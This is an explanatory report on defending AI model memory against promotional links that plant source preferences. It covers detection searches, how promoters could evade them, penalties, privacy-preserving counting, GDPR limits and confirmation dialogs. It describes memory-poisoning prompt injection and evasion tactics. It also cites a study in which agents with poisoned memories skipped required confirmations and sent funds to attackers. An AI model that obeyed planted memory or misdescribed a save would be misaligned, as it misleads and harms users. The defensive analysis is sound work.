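The most detailed detection method that a provider has published for promotional links is Microsoft's set of three searches for security teams. They cover links in email, links in Teams messages and, for customers who use its Safe Links service, clicks on links. Each search follows the same steps:

1. It selects addresses whose domain contains a name such as "copilot", "chatgpt" or "claude".
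2. It extracts and decodes the text in the parameter called "prompt" or "q".
3. It flags the address if that text contains one of seven words: remember, memory, trusted, authoritative, future, citation or cite.

Microsoft's sample searches are a sensible start for an organisation that has no access to its employees' stored memories. They use logs that the organisation already keeps, and it can read the instructions in each prompt they find. The searches cover a week, and Microsoft explains how to extend them to 30 days.

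However, they would miss a lot. A prompt that describes Tallowmere as the user's "go-to for payroll from now on" contains none of the seven words, and a prompt in German probably wouldn't contain any either. The search language also matches only whole words, so a search for "trusted" doesn't find "trust" and a search for "cite" doesn't find "citing".

The searches also check only two parameters, and they miss text after a "#" and links that open desktop apps. If an email contains a marketing company's tracking address that redirects to the assistant, the search of email links won't match the domain. Maren's button was on a web page, so her visit may not appear in any of the three logs. Microsoft suggests applying the same logic to web proxy logs and browser history, which would cover visits like hers.

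The searches will also flag some legitimate links, such as one that asks the assistant to summarize a paper and cite its sources. The searches don't compare users or measure whether a domain is unusual, so an analyst has to judge each result. A match shows only that someone received or clicked a link, not that the assistant saved anything.

Business customers can partly fill that last gap. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs, under the name MemoryUpdated, and that analysts can combine these records with their other data. An analyst could look for employees whose Copilot memory changed a few minutes after they clicked a flagged link. Finding six such employees whose links led to the same domain would be a small version of cross-user detection.

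Alonso (2026) published a related search. One part looks for the same suspicious phrase in several conversations with the same Copilot agent, on the theory that memory has carried the phrase from one to the next. This part can find phrases that persist, but it depends on a list of phrases and counts conversations, not promoted sources.

No provider appears to have said publicly that it compares memories across users to find promoted sources. Microsoft comes closest, saying only that it continuously monitors for new attack patterns. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that Defender for Office 365 would detect prompt injections in email and quarantine the clearest cases. This filtering protects inboxes and might stop some promotional links, but it doesn't examine what assistants have saved. Providers could be comparing memories without announcing it, since publishing the details would help promoters.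 Facebook withheld its thresholds for the same reason.

### How promoters could avoid detection

The easiest change for a promoter is to vary the wording, for example by having a language model write a new prompt for every page. Templates then become much less useful. But the prompt still has to identify Tallowmere somehow, or the assistant won't know what to recommend. The count for the target is therefore harder to evade than any comparison of wording.

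A slow campaign can stay below the weekly threshold. In the invented example, suppose Tallowmere adds three proposals a week to its normal 0.5. A weekly alarm set at 8 proposals has only a 28% chance of going off at any point in 12 weeks. But the domain would be expected to get 42 proposals over those 12 weeks instead of six, so a 12-week alarm set at 24 would almost certainly go off. Under the Poisson model, the 12-week alarm would rarely go off by chance. The provider should therefore count over several periods, perhaps a week, a quarter and a year.

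Cao and colleagues argue that slowing down costs attackers money, because their customers want a fixed number of Likes by a deadline. That argument is weaker here, because a button has no deadline and costs almost nothing to leave in place. They also give a formula for the maximum number of accounts that can act on one target without detection. With one-hour windows over a week, that maximum is about 10^49, which is too high to restrict a patient promoter in practice.

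A promoter can weaken the referring-site signal by spreading a campaign across many websites. If partner sites all carry buttons that promote Tallowmere, the count for Tallowmere still rises. If the promoter instead gives each site its own brand, the provider has to connect the sites through shared templates, tracking addresses or ownership, which is harder, and a false connection could implicate an innocent company. Google's policy on circumvention covers a similar tactic, in which an owner creates new sites or subdomains to keep breaking Google's rules.

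Well-known brands can hide a campaign in their normal traffic. Suppose a large software company usually gets 2,000 proposals a week and its new buttons add 100. The total rises by 5%, which could easily be due to chance or television advertising. But if 100 of the usual 2,000 come from links, the buttons have doubled the number that come from links. Sellers of fake Likes similarly had their accounts Like popular Pages to resemble ordinary users.

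A promoter could also avoid directly stating a preference for its product. *DriftGuard* cites an attack called MemCollusion that combines several harmless-looking fragments into a harmful whole. Tallowmere might plant one entry about liking simple payroll software and another about wanting a company founded by accountants. A count of entries that name Tallowmere would miss both. This seems less effective as advertising and much more work, so it probably isn't the first problem to solve.

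### Blocking the template and holding the preference

The provider should start with steps that do little damage if it is wrong. It can block the template by ignoring the request to remember in any link that matches it. Users like Maren still get the summary they clicked for, and the provider doesn't need to know who wrote the prompt.

The provider can also hold new preferences for Tallowmere unless the user clearly typed them. Blocking the name completely would take away a choice from real customers. The clean-up includes checking entries that the assistant has already saved.

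Both measures should expire, because a template may turn out to match harmless prompts and Tallowmere may remove its buttons. The provider could review each measure after, say, three months and drop it if the signals have gone.

### Penalising the website

Holding the preferences removes most of what Tallowmere hoped to gain, but if some entries still get through and the company isn't penalized for the rest, it has good reason to leave the buttons up. A provider might therefore stop accepting prefilled prompts from the site or, more severely, cite its pages less often.

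The second penalty can hurt users. If a hospital's marketing department adds a bad button, the hospital's medical pages are no less accurate. An assistant that avoids those pages will give worse answers to people who never saw the button. Refusing the site's prefilled prompts is a better first penalty because it applies only to the feature the site misused.

Search engines have faced this choice for years. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Google published the change on 15 May 2026 as a clarification of its existing rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results.

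It isn't clear that this covers Tallowmere's button, because planting a preference in ChatGPT or Claude doesn't manipulate Google Search. Google's rule against malicious practices fits better. It covers mismatches between what users expect and what they get, and a summary button that also edits the assistant's memory seems a fair example. But Google's own examples are malware, unwanted software and back button hijacking, in which a site interferes with the browser's back button.

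Microsoft's rules for its search engine, Bing, are closer. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* reports that in 2024 Microsoft warned site owners that prompt injections aimed at Bing's language models could lead to demotion or removal. Search Engine Journal reports that a February 2026 rewrite expanded this warning into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, which also covers Copilot. A button that targets Copilot could well break that rule. One that targets only Gemini or Claude apparently wouldn't, so each provider needs its own rule or an agreement with the search engines.

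Bing's staff prefer to act on a type of spam instead of a single site. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Krishna Madhavan of Bing, who wrote in July 2026 that "we do not do one offs". He was responding to questions about a site that had almost 90,000 pages in Bing's index and vanished from it after search specialists publicly criticised the site. Acting on the type is fairer to Tallowmere, because its competitors with the same plugin get the same treatment, but one mistake in the detector affects every matching site.

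### Framing and appeals

Penalties give a source's rivals a new reason to plant preferences for it. Suppose Brindlecote, a fictional rival, sends out links containing instructions for assistants to remember Tallowmere as a trusted source. If the provider penalises the source that the memories favour, Brindlecote can damage Tallowmere with little more than a mailing list. It could even click the links itself from a few dozen accounts.

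Account signals are useful again here, because a group of new accounts that do nothing except click Tallowmere links suggests that someone is staging a campaign. Looking for fake accounts doesn't help find Maren, though, because she is a real victim. The referring site is also some evidence, but software that Brindlecote controls can send a false Referer header.

Before it penalises Tallowmere, the provider should therefore visit Tallowmere's website, find the button and keep a copy of the page. Even then, Tallowmere may not be responsible, because a hacker, a plugin or an outside marketing agency may have added the prompt without the company's knowledge. The evidence justifies asking Tallowmere to remove the button by a deadline. The provider can penalise Tallowmere if the button is still there after the deadline or comes back in a slightly different form.

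When Google made back button hijacking an explicit violation, it gave site owners two months to make changes before enforcement began on 15 June 2026, according to its post *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026). Two months would also suit the summary buttons, since many site owners probably installed a plugin without thinking much about memory. The provider can block the template and hold the preferences during that time, so users don't have to wait for protection.

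Google's site reputation policy offers a model for appeals. It applies to outside content that a website publishes mainly to exploit the site's good ranking. Google notifies affected site owners, who can fix the problem or ask for reconsideration. In the European Economic Area, Google promises to answer quickly and explain its reasoning in more detail, and eligible sites can then take the dispute to mediation.

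In its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (28 August 2026), Google announced that, after discussions with the European Commission, it no longer applies manual penalties under this policy to results shown in the European Economic Area. It may instead rank the affected part of a site separately. Google remains worried that an overly broad reading of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, could hinder its work against manipulation. A large AI provider that also sells advertising or competes with the sites it penalises should expect similar questions from regulators.

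An appeal should go to a person who didn't make the original decision, and the provider should give the company enough evidence to answer the charge. The evidence would include the prompt, the page where the provider found it and the date, but not the names of users or the thresholds. If Tallowmere shows that Brindlecote sent the links, the provider should lift the penalty but keep holding the preferences, because Maren still didn't choose them.

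## Counting across users without reading their memories

To find Tallowmere's campaign, the provider has to compare the memories of many users, which also record illnesses, debts and religious beliefs. An analyst who can search every account for "trusts Tallowmere" could use the same access to find users who have HIV.

Most of what a memory contains doesn't help find a campaign. When the write gate handles a proposed source preference, it can send only the domain, the origin label and a fingerprint of the link's prompt to a separate counter. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a text, and identical texts produce identical codes. If the program blanks out the company's details first, prompts built from the same template will have the same code. For Maren's click, the counter would receive something like "tallowmere.example, link, 7f3a91" and nothing about her bakery.

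Even this can be sensitive, since a preference for the website of an HIV clinic or a debt charity reveals a lot about the user. The counter has to include preferences that users typed, because they establish a domain's normal level.

The fingerprint is less of a problem, since a promotional prompt is already on a public website. But people like Hunner put their own questions in the address, and anyone who guesses a question can compute its fingerprint and look for a match. The provider should send a fingerprint only when the prompt led to a proposed source preference, and should compute it with a secret key.

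The counter also has to detect repeat clicks, or Maren will count as three users after clicking three buttons. For this it needs only a code derived from her account with a key that the provider destroys every week. But a count over a whole quarter will then include some people more than once.

### Restricted access

The simplest option is an ordinary table of counts that only a few employees can open. Those employees can see exactly how many accounts have each preference, and privacy depends on the access rules and on the employees following them.

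Anthropic has used restricted access with much richer data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model summarises each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts can then study the groups without reading the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it applies four safeguards:

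- The model leaves private details out of the summaries.
- The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations.
- The model that describes the groups also leaves out private details.
- Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. A model judged whether the text was private too, although it was 98% accurate on a separate test set.

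Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to look for abuse. This version omits the minimum group size and the final check. Staff can trace its results to individual accounts, as Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, but only a small number of authorised people have access.

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of coordinated abuse. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were automated and working together. In another, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic's staff investigated before removing the accounts, because it doesn't act automatically on Clio's groups. Several of the attempts used formats that a simple text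 search would have missed.

These cases are good evidence that comparing users can expose abuse that no single conversation shows. But Anthropic found them with two of the four safeguards switched off. A provider looking for promoted sources can probably keep more of them on, because it doesn't need to know who the users are. Anthropic had to identify accounts because their owners were the offenders. Maren, by contrast, is a victim, and the provider can block Tallowmere's template for everyone without finding out who clicked.

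### Minimum counts

A provider can also use minimum-count release, which lets staff see a count only when it includes at least a certain number of users, say 50. This prevents staff from seeing that a single user prefers a particular clinic, but it also delays detection. If the count for Tallowmere grows by eight users a week, the company won't appear in the results until the seventh week.

People can sometimes work out a hidden count from the visible ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. A table of source preferences has the same weakness if it shows the total for a domain and how many of those preferences users typed, since subtraction gives the number that came from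 links. The provider should apply the minimum to every figure that staff could derive from the table.

The appendix describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside research groups studied Claude conversations with Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They couldn't, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially and keep fewer such phrases in the descriptions.

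To find campaigns, however, the provider looks for distinctive phrases shared by many unrelated users. Anthropic's research tool will probably get worse at finding these phrases as Anthropic makes it safer. A separate counter for source preferences avoids that conflict.

A separate counter is also harder to manipulate. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats in a local copy of Clio to make its descriptions reveal what somebody else had discussed. The victims' chats were synthetic medical conversations mixed with real public ones. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the chats, and what they extracted was almost always right.

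Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which weeks a study would cover, and the planted chats would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn the details of a study early, and that Anthropic didn't consider this kind of attacker in its audit.

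It's hard to say who is right about Clio. But promoters already get their text into other people's chats, so they could influence the summaries if a provider has a language model summarise those chats. Ordinary code that counts domains, labels and fingerprints doesn't follow instructions in them, although fake accounts could still push a domain over the minimum.

### Noise added by the provider

A minimum count gives no guarantee about what someone could learn by combining several results. Differential privacy does, by adding random noise so that any result is almost as likely with one person's data as without it:

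P(result with Maren's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Maren's data)

A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1, Maren's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Many systems also allow a small probability, δ, that this limit fails.

In the central version, the provider computes the exact count and adds noise before anyone sees the result. If each user can change a count by at most one, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough. With ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a campaign that reached 300 users might appear as 299 or 302.

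The noise matters more when the provider watches many domains at once. In the earlier invented example, with a million domains, an alarm set at eight proposals a week went off by chance about once every 16 weeks. Adding Laplace noise with ε = 1 would raise that to about 400 false alarms a week, because a few of the million random values would be large. To bring that number back down, the provider would have to raise the alarm threshold from 8 to about 17. It would then miss some smaller campaigns in any one week, but a quarterly count would catch many of them because it needs no more noise than a weekly count.

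Each result that includes Maren adds to her privacy loss. If she appears in two weekly counts and one quarterly count, each with ε = 1, her total ε is 3. This total grows slowly for most people because they rarely acquire a source preference. It would grow much faster if the provider counted everything in their chats.

Listing a domain at all can reveal that somebody prefers it. A system that doesn't know the domains in advance therefore shows only those whose noisy count passes a threshold. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, a system from Google Research for analysing private text, use this one:

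threshold = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 4 and δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 20. Chen and colleagues point out that such thresholds miss rare categories, which for a memory provider would include new campaigns. Their system partly compensates by having a language model suggest more categories from general knowledge. A memory provider can do better by searching the public web for summary buttons and adding the promoted domains to its list beforehand. Domains found this way don't come from user data, so they don't need the threshold.

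Chen and colleagues also note that separate counts for each attribute don't show how often the attributes occur together. The provider needs to know how many of Tallowmere's proposals came from links, so it should count each combination of domain and label.

Google has already used central differential privacy on real conversations with an assistant. *Urania* (2025) presents a counterpart to Clio that applies differential privacy throughout, including when the system groups conversations and chooses keywords to describe them, so its guarantee doesn't depend on a language model leaving out private details. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), Google used Urania to study what people ask for from its image generator, Nano Banana, because the researchers couldn't view individual conversations. The study examined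 trends in use and did not cover abuse.

### Noise added on each device

The user's device can also add noise to the data before sending it, so that the provider never receives a reliable answer from any one person. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) presents such a system for collecting statistics from software on people's computers. Google's Chrome browser used it, according to *Methods To Ensure Privacy Regarding Medical Data* (2022).

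The basic technique is randomised response. Suppose one million users' devices each report whether their owner has a preference for Tallowmere. With ε = 1, each device gives the true answer with a probability of 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. Even if nobody has the preference, about 269,000 devices will say yes. The provider can correct for this on average, but the estimate still has a standard error:

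√(n × e^ε) / (e^ε − 1) = √(1,000,000 × 2.718) / 1.718 ≈ 960 users

A campaign that reached 300 people is therefore invisible. To stand out by three standard errors, it would have to reach about 2,900.

Adding users doesn't solve the problem. With 100 million users, the standard error rises to about 9,600, but a campaign that reaches one in 100,000 of them affects only 1,000 people. The noise in a central count stays at 1.4 regardless of the number of users.

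A yes-or-no report also covers only one domain. RAPPOR can handle text, and *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) extends it to strings that the collector doesn't know in advance. RAPPOR also reuses part of each user's noise so nobody can recover the true answer by averaging many reports, but none of these features makes 300 people easier to detect.

A more basic objection is that most chat providers keep memories on their own servers, so adding noise on Maren's phone wouldn't hide a sentence from a provider that already stores it. Chrome's case differed because the information was on people's own computers. For an assistant, adding noise on the device makes sense only if the provider can't read the memories, either because they stay on the device or because the user holds the encryption key. For other providers, a central counter with a minimum and some noise seems best. Users would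 still have to trust the provider, as they already do when they chat.

### Secret-shared counting

Secret sharing splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing until a set number of them are combined. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) uses it so that the collector can read a reported value only after enough users have sent the same one. If the minimum is 50, a preference for a small clinic shared by fewer than 50 users stays unreadable even to the engineers who run the system, whereas a campaign that reached 300 people shows up with a count of exactly 300.

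Davidson and colleagues found that their system was 1,773 times faster and 24 times cheaper to run than the best existing alternative, so cost may no longer be much of an obstacle. *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (2020) presents another protocol for the same general problem. "Heavy hitters" are values that many people report.

Like device noise, secret-shared counting adds little when one provider already stores every memory, but it could be more useful between providers. Tallowmere's buttons may open five different assistants, so each company sees only some of the clicks. Secret-shared counting could let the companies find domains that are common across all five without showing each other their users' preferences. No provider seems to have announced anything like this, and competitors would first have to agree on labels and fingerprints.

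### Legal limits in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data. One of its explanatory recitals recognises a legitimate interest in processing that is strictly necessary for network and information security, including the integrity of stored data. A search for planted memories plausibly fits that description. The provider shouldn't reuse the counter for marketing, because studying users' preferred sources to sell advertising doesn't serve that security purpose.

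Data about health or religious belief has stronger protection, and a legitimate interest isn't enough by itself to justify processing it. This is a good reason to keep the text of memories out of the counter. But a clinic's domain may also reveal something about a user's health, so providers still have to decide how to handle such domains.

The GDPR also requires data minimisation: a company may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. If a domain, a label and a fingerprint are enough to find a campaign, the provider will struggle to justify searching whole memories.

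A separate GDPR principle, storage limitation, restricts how long the provider can keep the records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detecting sophisticated misuse requires storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts, so the company introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't explain why it needs 30 days in particular. A memory provider could delete the individual records after a few weeks and keep only the totals for its yearly comparisons.

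If those totals are anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to them. Draft guidelines from EDPB (2026), the board of EU data protection regulators, give three criteria for anonymity: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something about them. The law firm Freshfields notes that the inference criterion also covers aggregate figures, so a table of counts can fail it. The rules may still change. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the consultation on the draft runs until 30 October 2026, and EU lawmakers are discussing the definition of personal data. Until the rules are settled, the provider should treat any fingerprint stored with an account code as personal data.

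Business customers are a separate problem because, under the GDPR, a provider that handles a customer's data on the customer's behalf must generally follow that customer's instructions. It can't simply pool memories from different companies' employees. Anthropic left business customers out of both Clio's published results and the 2026 pilot, although it has run Clio on some business traffic for safety investigations.

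Some customers won't let the provider keep the data at all. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement that lets businesses store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems look for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August. If providers handled source preferences the same way, each customer would have only its own counts, which are usually too small to reveal a campaign.

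The provider can get around this by finding Tallowmere's domain and template in consumer accounts, then sending both to its business customers' systems, which check for matches locally without sharing anything about employees. This won't catch a campaign aimed only at businesses, for example through buttons on a supplier's private ordering site, because the campaign would never appear in consumer accounts.

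## Asking and warning the user

Counting proposals across users can show that somebody is promoting Tallowmere, but not whether Maren trusts the company. Only she knows that, so the provider sometimes has to ask her. It also sometimes has to warn her that an entry in her assistant's memory looks planted. The provider can use four designs, which differ most in what happens when she doesn't respond.

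| Design | When it appears | What it shows | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Just after a memory write | That memory has changed, ideally with the new entry | The entry stays and affects answers |
| Confirmation | Before a memory write | The proposed entry and where it came from | The system saves nothing |
| Later warning | When the provider comes to suspect a saved entry | The entry, its origin and the reason for suspicion | The provider decides; it should stop using the entry |
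| Settings page | When the user opens it | The sources the user has picked | No source gets special treatment |

A notice is good enough for a memory like "prefers metric units", where a mistake does little harm and Maren can correct it later. It is a poor defence against planted source preferences, because Tallowmere's preference stays in memory unless she reads the notice, understands it and acts on it. If the assistant asks for confirmation instead, it saves the preference only if she agrees.

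However, confirming an entry takes Maren's attention while she is busy with something else. If a background process proposes the entry overnight, the assistant can't ask her about it until she next opens the app. By then she may have forgotten the button, so the assistant has to remind her where the entry came from.

### What assistants show now

ChatGPT has used the first design. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the help page for a recap feature launched in December 2025, states that ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a saved memory. As of late October 2026, OpenAI's main help page on memory doesn't mention such a notice or a confirmation.

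ChatGPT may show the notice only for memories saved during a conversation, because its background process may run when no conversation is open. The main help page describes ways to check memories afterwards, such as opening a memory listed under an answer and marking it as not relevant.

To check saved memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, users go through six levels of menus and then select "Manage saved memories", according to Microsoft's instructions from February 2026. Microsoft says that people who suspected something was wrong wouldn't know how to check or fix it.

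ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also offer temporary conversations that don't contribute to memory (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *What should AI forget?*). But the user has to choose this mode at the start, and someone who clicks a summary button has no particular reason to.

### Whether people read such messages

Assistants save most memories without being asked, and the user may never learn of them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, found that 96% of entries were saved without a direct command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly found that only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates came from direct commands. A provider that asked before every save would therefore mostly be asking about saves the user hadn't requested.

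There is little evidence on whether people pay attention to messages about memory. The closest is *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 18 ChatGPT users in China, most of them young and well educated. One participant had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. Another was unsure whether a memory function existed. A third wanted a warning icon that would show each update and let the user choose whether to accept it.

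Zhang and colleagues suggest that assistants could hold new memories in a "pending" state until the user approves, edits or rejects them. They also warn that more control can mean more mental effort and fatigue. People said in interviews what they wanted, but they may act differently after many approval requests.

Browser warnings have been studied for longer. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a field study of more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a website's security certificate, the figures were about a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. People don't ignore every warning, and the design probably matters a good deal, although the two browsers' users may also have differed.

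Those warnings covered the whole page and were fairly rare. A memory notice is a small line near an answer the user is trying to read, and it may appear several times a week. People respond less to something the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Anderson and colleagues found a large drop in visual processing the second time participants saw the same security warning.

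Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of the commands a coding agent proposes are probably ones its user wants, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But if people approve almost everything, a harmful request has a good chance of getting through.

To find out whether asking users to approve new memories protects them, a provider needs to measure how often they approve entries they did not choose. It could recruit volunteers, use test links to plant harmless source preferences, and mix the resulting approval questions with questions about preferences the volunteers typed themselves. The questions work fairly well if volunteers approve 90% of their own preferences and 10% of the planted ones, but are useless as a defence if they approve 90% of both. The test should run for several weeks, because a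 single session wouldn't show whether volunteers begin to approve entries out of habit.

### A confirmation that the model could skip

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, is often summarised as showing that confirmation doesn't stop poisoned memories. The researchers studied agents that handle cryptocurrency. They built a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks, divided into basic transactions (such as transfers), trading, and a third group that covers voting in online organisations and managing digital collectibles. They then inserted false memories into the agents' context and tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

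The "confirmation" was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer gives the model, to show the details of any transaction and go ahead only after the user confirmed in a reply. Nothing outside the model enforced this, and the paper doesn't mention any people answering the questions.

The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The baseline is a default prompt without such an instruction.

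| Task group | Attacks that succeeded: default | With confirmation | Ordinary tasks completed: default | With confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transactions | 90% | 29% | 86% | 19% |
| Trading | 86% | 45% | 84% | 29% |
| Voting and collectibles | 82% | 70% | 96% | 63% |

Confirmation reduced the attacks considerably in two of the groups, but it also stopped most of the ordinary work there. This is probably because the model's request for confirmation often went unanswered, which would block legitimate transfers as well as attacks. With the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, attacks on basic transactions fell from 80% to 18%, but the model completed 12 of the 25 ordinary tasks, down from 21.

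The instruction helped least in the voting group, where the false memories were the most manipulative. One of the paper's sample memories contained an order to vote for a certain proposal first and a claim that somebody had already approved this, so no confirmation was necessary. A model that accepts such a memory as true has a reason not to ask. Newer models may follow the instruction more reliably than the paper's, which are now old, but an attacker can still try to persuade them to ignore it.

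In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a summary for Princeton's AI lab, d'Oleire Uquillas writes that forcing confirmation "didn't help much". That description fits the voting group better than the other two. He adds that the agent would ask for permission but still offer the attacker's address as the default, so a user who approved the transfer without checking the address would send money to the attacker.

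The experiment shows that a provider shouldn't let the model decide whether to ask the user for confirmation, though it doesn't measure how carefully people read confirmations. Patlan and colleagues suggest confirming risky actions through a separate channel, such as a message to the user's phone, but they consider manual confirmation a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. For a memory write, the separate channel can be a dialog that the write gate opens outside the conversation.

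### Building a confirmation for Tallowmere's entry

In most cases, the gate holds what Tallowmere's link proposes and asks nothing. But suppose Maren reads the summary and types "yes, remember that". Her reply is ambiguous, so the provider has to ask her about the source preference separately. It could do so in five steps:

1. **Finish the summary first.** Maren clicked to get a summary, and if the question appears before it, she may think she has to agree in order to get it.
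2. **Put the entry in a fixed form.** Ordinary code fills in a template with the site's domain and a subject from the provider's own list. The result is "Prefers tallowmere.example for accounting questions."
3. **Look up the origin.** The code takes this from the stored origin label and from what the browser reported when the link opened.
4. **Show the dialog outside the conversation.** Maren answers with a button, and nothing she types in the chat counts as approval.
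5. **Save exactly the line that she saw.** If she closes the dialog, ignores it or carries on typing, the system saves nothing.

The dialog might look like this:

> **Prefer tallowmere.example in future answers?**
>
> The request to remember this site came from a link on tallowmere.example, which opened this chat.
>
> Memory to save: "Prefers tallowmere.example for accounting questions."
>
> **Don't save** (default) | Save

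The weak alternative is a box with the words "Save to memory?" and the buttons "Yes" and "No". Maren has just read a summary she found useful, so she could reasonably think the assistant is offering to save it. If she presses "Yes", she approves a preference that the box didn't show. The provider's record of her approval would be worse than no record, because later checks would treat the preference as hers.

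The title of the better dialog describes the effect on future answers because people may not realise that a line in memory changes how the assistant ranks products. The sentence about the link shows Maren that the site itself asked for the preference, which gives her a reason to hesitate. She can still press "Save" if she likes Tallowmere's guides.

The provider shouldn't claim more about the link than it knows. If the browser didn't report which website the link was on, the dialog should say only that the request came from a link. If the link was on a partner's website, the dialog should name both sites. It also shouldn't call the request an attack, because Tallowmere's rival, Brindlecote, could have sent the link to damage Tallowmere.

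The dialog should both show "Don't save" as the default and treat it as the default. For example, if the dialog opens while a user is typing and they press Enter to send a message, that key press must not select "Save".

Published recommendations on memory notices mostly concern privacy. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in commercial agents, proposes short notices at the time of storage that give the category of information, its purpose, how long the provider will keep it and the risks. For riskier categories, it proposes that the system ask for consent. Maren would learn a lot from such a notice about an entry on her health. For Tallowmere's entry, the notice would omit the most useful information, which is who asked for the entry.

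### How the dialog can fail

A promoter can try to get its own wording into the dialog. If the provider quoted marketing copy like the passages Microsoft found, Maren would see an advertisement in the provider's typeface, next to a "Save" button. The copy could also claim that the assistant had verified the site.

The fixed form prevents most of this because the promoter controls almost nothing in it except the domain. A promoter can still register a domain that looks like a well-known one, so the dialog should show the whole domain in plain text, without the site's logo or description of itself.

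Some entries, such as facts from a file that Maren asked the assistant to remember, don't fit a template, so the dialog has to quote them. It should display the text without formatting or working links, clearly mark it as a quotation, and show every character that the system will store. If the entry is too long to show in full, the gate should refuse it instead of showing only the beginning, because the harmful part could be further down.

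If the provider lets the model write the question, the model can also describe the entry misleadingly. Tallowmere's prompt, which the model has read, could contain an instruction to describe the save as an update to Maren's accounting settings. Even without an attack, a model might shorten "prefers tallowmere.example for accounting questions" to "your interest in accounting". Maren would then approve the harmless description, and the system would save the preference for tallowmere.example.

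To avoid this, the code that builds the dialog should read the same record that the memory system will save. Once Maren approves it, the system should store that record and not ask the model to write the memory again. Her approval should apply only to the line she saw. If a background process later turns it into "relies on Tallowmere for financial decisions", the new entry needs its own approval.

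Asking in the conversation has a similar weakness. If the assistant ends a long answer by offering to remember Tallowmere and Maren replies "sure, and what about pensions?", it is hard to tell what she agreed to.

Too many questions cause trouble even if each of them is clear. Without a limit, the provider might ask Maren about Tallowmere each time she clicks one of its buttons. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she presses "Save" by mistake or out of impatience, and that each question is independent of the others. The chance that she approves at least one of ten questions is:

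1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If she gets used to the questions, the later ones would probably be riskier than the first. Each question also shows her Tallowmere's name, so the company gets some free advertising even when she refuses.

The gate should therefore record a refusal and stop prompting Maren about that site unless she brings up the preference herself. It should keep this record outside the model's context, because a note that she doesn't want to prefer Tallowmere could bias answers against the company. Similar questions about other sites can wait on a page that she opens when she wants to, and they expire if she never opens it.

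### Warning about an entry that has already had an effect

A later warning is for an entry that passed the gate and that the provider suspected only after finding a campaign. By then, the entry may have influenced several answers.

The provider can't rely on Maren to notice. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 278 people in the United States. Participants imagined buying four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, then read an AI summary of reviews and a set of real reviews. The order of the two varied, and participants rated the product again after each source so the researchers could measure how much it changed their ratings.

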